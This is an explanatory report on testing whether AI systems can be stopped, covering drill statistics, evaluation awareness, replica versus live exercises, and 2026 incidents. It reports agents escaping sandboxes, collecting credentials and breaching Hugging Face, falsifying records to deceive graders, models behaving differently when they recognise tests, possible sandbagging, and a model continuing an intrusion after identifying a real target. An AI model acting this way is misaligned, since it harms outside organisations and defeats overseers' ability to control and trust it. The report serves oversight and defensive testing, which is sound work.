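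To find out how often a stop might fail, the retailer has to count trials. Suppose every drill has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n drills all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 20%, only about one in 800 sets of 30 drills would have no failures, so a retailer that has run 30 drills without a failure can reasonably doubt that p is that high.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

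p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few drills, this is about 3/n.

| Clean drills in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. If one of the 30 had failed, the upper bound would be about 15%.

Staff doing one drill a week would need more than 57 years to complete 2,995 drills. An automated test of the stop command that runs every five minutes would reach that number in about ten days. The retailer can therefore set a tight upper limit on how often the command fails, but not on how often the people who have to use it fail.

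The more often people intervene, the tighter the limit needs to be. If the retailer has to stop its agent twice a year, a 1% failure rate means one failed stop every 50 years on average. If operators intervene ten times a day in another system, the same rate means an average of one failure every ten days.

Organisations often test the steps of an intervention separately because short tests are cheaper. But small failure rates add up across the steps. If five independent steps each work 98% of the time, all five will work in only 90.4% of attempts.

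Testing each of the five steps 30 times without a failure gives the same 9.5% upper bound on the failure rate of the whole sequence as running the sequence 30 times without a failure, but only if the steps are independent. Separate tests also leave out the handovers between steps.

### Why real drills count for less

Real drills are rarely independent. Suppose the 30 drills are three scenarios repeated ten times each, and whether the stop works depends only on the scenario. The retailer then effectively has three trials, and the bound is 63%. The repeats still show how much the stopping time varies, but they provide little evidence of how the stop would perform in a fourth scenario.

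Drills may also fail to represent real incidents. Suppose one incident in ten takes down the login service, and the stop always fails when that happens. If every drill leaves the login service running, the retailer could complete 2,995 drills without a failure and calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, when the true rate is at least 10%. A digital twin that no longer matches its asset, or operators who are expecting an alarm, can bias every trial in the same direction, and running more trials can't correct that bias.

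The system also changes between drills. When engineers fix a fault, their earlier successful drills tested a version that no longer exists, so strictly they should restart the count. They can reasonably keep some of the earlier evidence if the change was small and had nothing to do with stopping the system, but that decision rests on their judgement about the software rather than on the drill results.

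### Very rare failures

Some systems need to be much more reliable than testing can demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that one copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

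Engineers can predict the final reliability from the improvement they see as they remove bugs only if they assume that the trend continues far beyond anything they have observed. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

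Adding a backup doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the retailer has two stop controls, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. The retailer could support the 1% figures with about 300 clean trials of each control, but it would need almost 30,000 clean trials of the pair to confirm the combined figure directly. Without those trials, it has to assume that the failures are independent.

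Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can expose shared failures when these are fairly common, but can't rule them out at the very low rates that life-critical systems require.

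Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

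Controls that people seldom use can be tested in much less time. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test would take only 16 days if a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. They point out that few real-time systems are like this. A stop command comes fairly close, since people rarely use it and engineers can test it quickly, but a drill that involves the night shift takes too long.

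### AI that can recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently in a replica if it can tell that it is in a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. The refund agent might obey a stop message in the staging copy but ignore the same message in live use, or the other way round.

AI models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI models being tested from 333 records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

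Li and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study in which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents using tools. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different records and questions. Changing only the questions could shift a model's score by up to 0.08.

These scores are best treated as an upper limit on how often a model recognises a test unprompted. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, and even one that can may never consider the possibility while it works. A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mentioning that it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026)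 reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

A model's awareness of being tested matters for a drill only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that it has already influenced the results of tests that rely on models' behaviour. Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know about the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a forbidden but tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task,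 and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether models respect warnings. The researchers compared six models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

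What the models thought the test was about may explain the result. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. The researchers caution that the test situations only roughly matched the real ones and that six models is a small sample.

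A stop drill could give misleading results if the model treats the stop order as fake. In Munirathinam's experiment, some of the halt notices arrived at the end of a command's output, where an attacker might also hide instructions. Some models may have ignored the notice because they took it for an attack. If so, their behaviour in the experiment could be a poor guide to how they would treat a clearly genuine order.

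The studies point in different directions, so organisations can't correct their test results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Developers also don't always report the direction of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published assessment of its Mythos 5.2 model. Using tools that inspect the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

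More realistic tests help, but a test can become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as a test. The clues can be inconsistent replies from tools, made-up data or an obstacle that looks too convenient. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal records, but thinks models may still recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

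The retailer can run two rough checks itself. It can mix records from the staging copy with live ones and ask the model which are which. It can also run the drill with and without a sentence telling the agent that this is a test. If the agent stops more often with the sentence, its obedience depends on whether it treats the situation as a test. If there is no difference, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have identified the staging copy in both runs.

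### Stops that don't rely on the AI's behaviour

A test is much less vulnerable to evaluation awareness if it examines a mechanism that works whatever the AI does. If the payment provider refuses a revoked key, the key fails even if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. As in the stand-down drill, a script can replace the model, so engineers can repeat the check thousands of times. The statistical bound is also more meaningful because variation in the model's behavior doesn't affect the results.

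Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction for machines. A hardware interlock can enforce a safety limit even if nobody has verified the AI that controls the machine. The safety claim then depends on the interlock's sensors, speed and ability to stop the equipment, so engineers need evidence about those rather than the AI's judgement.

This works only if the interlock is independent of the AI and uses separate sensors. A stop command that waits in the same blocked queue as the AI's commands isn't independent either. Singh and colleagues therefore want the record of an emergency-stop test to include the event that triggered the stop, the measured delay, and the final state of the equipment under load.

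A script can't find every way around a mechanism, though. A capable agent might discover another account or persuade a colleague to issue the refund. Red-teamers can use an AI model to search for such routes, but that model may also recognize that it is being tested. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers it possible for models to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test. If the attacking model does so, the mechanism will look stronger than it is.

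### What failing and passing show

An organisation usually learns more from a failed drill than from a passed one. A pass shows only that the stop button worked on that occasion. If one worker keeps issuing refunds after someone presses the button, the button doesn't reliably halt every worker in the replica, however many earlier drills passed.

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 20% chance that its stop has a serious fault. Suppose also that a drill would expose such a fault half the time, and that 5% of drills on a sound system fail because of a problem in the replica. A failed drill should then raise the retailer's estimate from 20% to about 71%, while a passed drill should lower it only to about 12%.

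A more demanding drill would make a pass more informative. If the drill could expose the fault nine times in ten, a pass would reduce the chance of the fault being present to under 3%. The retailer therefore gains more from adding the scenarios most likely to break the stop than from repeating an easy one. It can also make some conditions harsher than in live use, such as by slowing the network or doubling the number of workers. If the stop still works, the retailer has less reason to worry about small errors in the replica.

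A failure may also come from the replica itself, which might have an expired certificate or a database too small for the load. Engineers should trace the cause and check whether the live system has the same weakness. They should take similar care with failures that depend on the AI's behaviour, because OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use.

Before the drills begin, the team should decide what counts as a fault in the replica, and it should report every drill it excludes. Otherwise it may be tempted to blame the replica for every failure. If five of 40 drills failed and the team excluded all five as problems with the staging copy, it could report 35 clean drills and an upper bound of 8.2% on the failure rate, although one in eight of the original drills failed. Singh and colleagues warn that leaving out failed scenarios can make a result seem to cover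 more than it does, even if every remaining record is authentic.

### Why replicas are still useful

Some interventions are too dangerous to practise for the first time outside a replica, which is also the safest place to find out what happens when an attempt to stop the system fails.

Engineers can repeat the same incident exactly in a replica. They can restore the starting state, change only the alarm and see how much sooner operators respond. They can't do this with live incidents, which differ in many ways at once.

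A replica may also be more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how well each will perform. If everything runs twice as fast in the staging copy, two stop buttons will both look faster than they are, but the faster one will probably still be faster in live use. Similarly, in OpenAI's study of warnings, the test gave misleadingly low scores, but models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

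Comparisons can still go wrong if the replica favours one design. For example, a stop button that sends a message over the network may beat one that cuts a connection directly only because the staging network is almost idle. Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a robotics method that checks for this by comparing designs on matching simulated and real tasks. If the ranking is the same in both, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator's ranking of similar designs.

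Organisations can also build replicas of incidents that have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that when it improved its models' results on tests based on real incidents, the models also behaved more safely in use. It advised making tests resemble real work in content and length. Although this is the company's own account, it is evidence that improvements in tests carry over to live use, and most drills have no such evidence.

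OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. A replay can't show how the agents would have reacted to an intervention.

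A new incident in September also tested how staff responded. A model in training reached the live internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One incident can't establish how often monitoring and staff would do as well.

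## Exercises on live systems, and tests that reach them by accident

Even a very good replica leaves some doubts about an intervention until somebody tries it on the live system. Organisations that run live exercises deliberately need ways to keep them from causing the harm they are meant to prevent. In 2026, several tests of AI models reached live systems by accident.

### What only the live system can show

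Permissions are a simple example. Engineers who build a staging copy give each account the access the drill requires, but live accounts have gone through years of job changes, expired certificates and hurried exceptions. If the on-call operator has never halted the real refund agent from their own account, nobody knows whether that account has permission to do it.

Live data can also be larger and messier than the data in a replica. The Meta alignment director whose agent deleted her emails said she had used it for weeks on a small practice inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and she believes this removed her instruction to ask before acting.

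Other firms' systems are hard to copy. A payment provider, for example, may limit how many cancellations it accepts each minute, and the limit may depend on how busy its other customers are. A copy also leaves out dependencies that nobody has identified. Google's planners discovered the overcrowded cafeterias only because their earthquake exercise disrupted real offices.

A drill with chosen participants also doesn't test the ordinary rota. On the night of a real incident, one engineer may be on holiday, another may be busy fixing a broken checkout page, and the duty manager may have a new phone number that nobody has written down.

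### Keeping a live exercise small

Operators can test the live stop without a live fault by halting a healthy agent, timing how long each worker takes to stop, and then restarting the agent. If customers send 60 complaints an hour, stopping one of the 20 workers for ten minutes gives each of the others about 5% more work, which no customer would notice. Stopping all 20 for ten minutes delays about ten complaints.

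Detection is harder to test this way because a healthy agent gives staff nothing to detect. The retailer could place 50 orders from its own test accounts and have one worker refund them without checking for returned goods. At £40 each, £2,000 would go through the real payment provider and come back to the retailer's own cards, minus any fees. A mistake in choosing the accounts would send unchecked refunds to real customers, so a separate program should reject any payment from that worker to a card that isn't on the test list.

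The organisers also need a tested way to abort the exercise, which Google's engineers lacked when they blocked a database. Letting a program trigger the abort at a preset limit helps, because people who have spent weeks planning an exercise may be reluctant to end it.

Running an exercise in quiet hours affects fewer customers, but the engineers should be awake. A Tuesday morning in February would suit the retailer better than a night during the January sales, although an exercise then wouldn't test whether the stop works under the January load.

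Anyone about to do work that might damage data should first test a backup by restoring it. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the wrong server while repairing a database. The regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing. Staff recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for the staging environment about six hours earlier, but they lost the changes made since then.

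If one worker stops and restarts cleanly, the operators can move on to five and then to all 20, checking the payment ledger after each step. Some faults appear only at the last step, such as the overload that occurred when many copies of Google's Service Control restarted together.

### Streaming services and banks

Netflix has published some of the most detailed accounts of fault injection in production. By 2017 its engineers had gone beyond switching off random servers and built ChAP, a platform for controlled experiments. It sends a small share of real viewers' requests to a copy of a service with a deliberate fault, and an equal share to a copy without one. It compares how often viewers in each group manage to start a video, and ends the experiment automatically if the group with the fault does much worse.

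Netflix also practises moving all its traffic out of one of the cloud regions it rents from Amazon. When an Amazon outage hit one of those regions in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief dip in service and credited the exercises. By 2018 its engineers had cut the time needed to leave a region from about 45 minutes to under ten. These are the company's own accounts, and one mild outage can't show what would have happened without the practice. The shorter time is better evidence, because engineers measured it on the live system in repeated exercises.

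Banks use live exercises to test how they respond to attackers. The Bank of England introduced its CBEST scheme for these exercises in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists study who might attack a particular bank and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's production systems over several weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the ordinary security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. The control team can halt the red team at any time.

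If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it help, such as a working account, so the test also covers the later stages of an attack. An intervention drill could work the same way. If nobody has noticed the wrong refunds after 20 minutes, the organisers can record a missed alarm and then tell the operator about the fault, so they still learn how long the halt takes.

The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries that list recurring weaknesses, such as poor password practices and gaps in detecting intruders. The summaries help other banks decide what to fix, but they don't measure how much the tests improve a bank's response to a later attack.

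### Operators who cannot experiment

People who test in production argue that their systems change too often for any replica to stay up to date. They also argue that failures will happen anyway, so a small one at ten in the morning, with the engineers watching, is better than a large one at night. On this view, an exercise is worthwhile if it causes smaller losses than it prevents.

That calculation works for Netflix because the worst likely result of an experiment is that some people can't watch a film for a few minutes. The operator of a nuclear reactor can't limit the possible harm to something so minor. A hospital can't assign 1% of its patients to a ward without power, and a grid operator who causes a blackout to practise ending it may be unable to restart the network. The risk of a disaster, even a very unlikely one, can outweigh what such an exercise would teach.

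These operators still test parts of their live systems. Hospitals regularly run their emergency generators under load. Reactor staff measure how fast control rods drop into the core, usually around a planned shutdown. Grid companies check that certain power stations can start without electricity from the network. Chemical plants check that emergency valves aren't stuck by moving them part of the way, which doesn't stop production. Operators rely on simulators for the full emergency.

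The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Netflix doesn't delete its customers' accounts to see whether it can restore them, and a hospital can switch off an AI scheduling tool for an afternoon while staff use paper. Whether to test on a live system depends on whether the organisers can limit the harm and reverse it, and this can differ between two actions on the same system.

### The Chernobyl turbine test

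The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine began as a test of a safety measure. If the station lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would need time to take over. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still slowing down could power the cooling pumps in the meantime. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, reconstructs the events and corrects the group's 1986 account, which had put most of the blame on the operators.

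Staff planned to run the test during a routine shutdown, with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. On the afternoon of 25 April, the grid controller in Kyiv asked the station to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours. A new shift took over at midnight. Half an hour later the reactor's power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators could raise it only to about 200. They had to withdraw most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, to reach even that level, but they went ahead with the test.

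At such low power, this type of reactor was unstable because the reaction sped up as more of the cooling water boiled. The test began at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. After 36 seconds, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drives all the control rods into the core. Each rod had a section of graphite below it, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rod moved down. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up. Power surged within seconds and explosions destroyed the reactor. INSAG-7 concludes that the shutdown may well have been the decisive contribution to the surge.

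Measurements at another plant had shown this effect in 1983. The designers informed other stations but didn't correct the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous pressing the button could be with so many rods withdrawn.

| Safeguard | What happened at Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| A small share of the system | The test involved the whole reactor |
| A tested abort | Nobody had tried the shutdown button with the reactor in this state |
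| A condition that ends the exercise | Power fell far below the planned range, and the test continued |
| Suitable timing and prepared staff | The delay left the test to a night shift that had little time to prepare |
| Review by people who understand the hazard | Planners treated it as an electrical test, without a full review of its effects on the reactor |
| Automatic protection left on | Staff had disabled a shutdown that would have started when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test |

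Leaving the automatic shutdown on might not have saved the reactor, because it would have moved the same rods. Staff had a better opportunity when the power first fell. They could have stopped the test then without knowing about the graphite, and needed only a rule that ended the test outside the planned range and the authority to follow it. A simulator would have helped only if its makers had included the graphite effect, because otherwise trainees would have seen the button shut the reactor down.

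### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The staff at Chernobyl knew that they were working on a live reactor, but in July 2026 OpenAI's staff believed that they were testing models in sealed sandboxes. The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit software weaknesses. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, which made the agents in the sandboxes more dangerous than the ones its customers use.

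The agents got out through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals beforehand. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | Similar activity continues in June |
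| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the shared service | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, shut it down and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cyber-security evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face has disclosed a break-in the day before | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
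| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Staff investigate and soon stop the evaluations |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected match ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The detection step worked on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The decision step failed, because staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let the evaluation continue. Staff intervened on 5 July, but the managers responsible for incident response did not realise how important the messages between agents were. Staff closed the routes they had found. The evaluations resumed two days later, and within another day agents reached the internet through a different flaw that nobody knew about.

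OpenAI now expects its teams to pause flagged activity unless they can rule out a real problem, which addresses the decision of 27 June. A similar rule for restarting would address what happened on 7 July. It could require staff to explain why the agents had tried to leave and to show that a second barrier would hold if the first failed.

Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack itself, largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions and says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. The first recorded action was early on 9 July and the last was on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes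 the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI did not know until a week later that its agents were responsible.

The team at Hugging Face may also have been lucky. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and that the activity then declined. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records. About 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

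OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and more than 50 had joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message. By then, halting the agent that sent the first message would have achieved little. METR also found that about 7% of the records it examined contained small passages that agents had falsified to try to deceive the program that would score them. An investigator who relied on the agents' own records could have missed some of what they did.

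METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI could redact confidential information, and the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the evidence on those points comes from OpenAI.

The clean-up shows how long residual activity can last. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A day earlier, agents in a separate evaluation had found keys left over from the previous break-in and used them to regain administrator access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version running with little traffic. As with the twentieth refund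 worker, staff can't confirm a stop without a complete list of what is running.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The company stopped all its cyber-security evaluations on the first day of the review and had found three incidents by the second day. In six runs, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

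The test machines had an open internet connection because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so these models did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach live systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and when they came across real companies, they mostly took them for part of the exercise. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test, but here the models treated live systems as targets because they wrongly believed they were still in one.

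No member of staff stopped any of the six runs, and how each incident ended depended largely on luck or on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in all four of its runs, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry's security system removed it. An internal research model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

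Anthropic says that its most recent model behaved best but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it thinks Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths to publish the package. An organisation planning a test can prevent an operational failure more easily than a failure of a model's values.

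An engineer who tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have found the connection at once. Reading more records would have been slower. The six runs were among 141,006, so a reviewer who read 1,000 records at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

### What to check before a test

The first check is for outbound connections. An engineer can put a small program in the sandbox that tries to reach a server the organisation owns outside it, by every route the agent could use. Every attempt should fail and set off an alarm. The program should run before every test and at intervals during it, because someone may change the network between runs. The engineer should also run it from each shared service that the agent can contact. This check would have caught Anthropic's open connection. It would probably have missed the flaws that OpenAI's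 agents exploited, because nobody knew about them. The network around the sandbox therefore needs a second barrier that works even if an agent takes over everything inside.

The organisers should next list every credential in the replica and try each one against the live system. A staging version of the refund agent often starts with a copy of the live configuration, which may include the live payment key. Each group of agents should have its own credentials that expire when the test ends. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the shared service, and has since removed it from new research work.

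A test can reach a real target if an invented name or address belongs to someone. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the partner had invented a company whose name matched a real website. Internet standards reserve some web address endings, such as ".test" and ".example", so that nobody can register them. The retailer should use these endings for its invented customers, along with card numbers from the payment provider's test range. It should also search the replica for real phone numbers and email addresses, so that a drill doesn't send 500 apologies to actual customers.

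The written instructions are an additional safeguard that takes little effort. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Organisers can list the permitted targets and tell the agent to stop if it finds anything else. They should also check that the agent can complete the task. METR found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. An agent may ignore its instructions, so neither measure can replace the barriers.

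Finally, somebody must be able to stop the test from outside the replica, because an agent that takes over its own machines may also control any stop command that runs on them. The retailer could cut the network connection, as in the refund drill, or shut down the machines through an account with the cloud provider. OpenAI is building tools that will let responders halt every evaluation of a certain type, or every run of a certain agent, across the company. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

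The organisers need to test the outside stop separately, while the sandbox contains only a harmless script. They should also agree who will contact an outside organisation if a test reaches one. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the companies on the Monday.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face incident, an order from the US government forced a large, unplanned shutdown of a live system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after it had released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a suspension but complied.

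The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. It could shut off these models while its others kept running, but it could not block one group of users without blocking the rest. An organisation can look for such gaps in a tabletop exercise by listing the partial stops a regulator, a customer or a court might demand and checking whether the console has a control for each.

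The stop also had to pass through other companies. Their public notices give a rough idea of how it spread.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the order | 12 June, 21:21 | |
| Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 13 June, 00:50 | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 13 June, 01:26 | 4 hours 5 minutes |
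| Notion, which makes office software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 13 June, 03:04 | 5 hours 43 minutes |

The times come from copies of the companies' status pages in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). They show when each company posted a notice, which may be before or after the models stopped answering. Anthropic's lawyers and managers also needed time to read the order, so the delay doesn't measure how fast engineers could disable a model in an emergency. To measure that, Anthropic and its partners would have to record when each platform delivered its last answer.

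Customers coped in different ways. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved its customers' agents to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and claims that no agent had any downtime. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, instead returned a clear error to anyone who asked for Fable 5 by name, and stopped choosing it automatically.

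An automatic replacement keeps the service running, but the customer may never have tested the replacement model in that role. In Munirathinam's experiments, some models usually obeyed a halt notice and others never did, so a retailer that had tested its stop procedure with Fable 5 would have little evidence about how Opus 4.8 would respond. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, of the research firm Gartner, advise companies to choose the fallback according to the risk of each task rather than rely on the vendor's default. For the refund agent, that might mean letting the replacement write to customers while staff approve the payments.

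Automatic model replacement can also defeat an intervention. Suppose the refund agent misbehaves because of a faulty rule in its harness, and an operator blocks the model to stop the agent. If the software then switches to another model, the agent continues under the same rule. A drill should therefore have engineers block the model and check the ledger to see whether the agent has stopped or just changed models.

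The fallback may also fail when many customers need it at once. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 12 minutes of errors on that model the same night. The notice gives no cause, and extra traffic may not have been responsible, since Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a similar 22-minute problem on 8 June, before Fable 5 was available. A retailer can't use its own staging copy to find out whether a provider has enough spare capacity, but it can ask the provider and keep a fallback that uses a different company's model or no model at all.

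The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the large cloud platforms later. Notion closed its incident late on the evening of 1 July, almost 19 days after opening it. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 until the customers switched them back by hand, so anyone who missed the announcement could have kept using the substitute without realising it.

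Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so a customer who had restored the old settings could still receive some answers from Opus 4.8. Before declaring a recovery complete, staff should check which model is answering and repeat the tests they ran before the suspension.

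## What laws and official guidance ask for

A rule about stopping an automated system may require only that a stop control exists, or it may also require someone to test the control, perhaps on the live system, and name a person or body to check the result. At the end of 2026, the firmest testing duties apply to traders, banks and grid operators. Rules and advice for AI mostly require or recommend a control and leave the testing to the company that sells or runs the system.

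The EU's rules on algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589), its Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance (DORA) and the North American grid standard CIP-009 already bind companies. The EU's AI Act is law, but its main duties do not apply yet. Cyber-security agencies have issued several sets of advice relevant to stopping AI. Proposals in the United States include a House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

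| Instrument | Must a stop control exist? | Must someone test it? | On the live system? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes, to cancel orders that have not yet traded | Yes, every year | No, and tests must not affect live trading | The firm's own risk and audit staff |
| DORA | Plans to contain incidents and recover from them | Yes, every year | Yes for selected firms, normally every three years | A public authority attests to the live test |
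| CIP-009 | No, only a recovery plan | Yes, the plan, every 15 months | No | Auditors from the grid's reliability bodies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, before sale | Allowed but not required | Usually the provider itself |
| UK interim advice on AI agents | Advised | No duty | No duty | The organisation itself |
| Joint guidance on AI agents | Advises reversibility and containment | No duty | No duty | The organisation itself |
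| 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control | Advises failsafes | No duty | No duty | The organisation itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | No explicit duty | No | The Department of Homeland Security, after ordering a stop |
| California recommendations | Yes | Yes, periodically | For legislators to decide | An independent organisation |

### Traders, banks and grid operators

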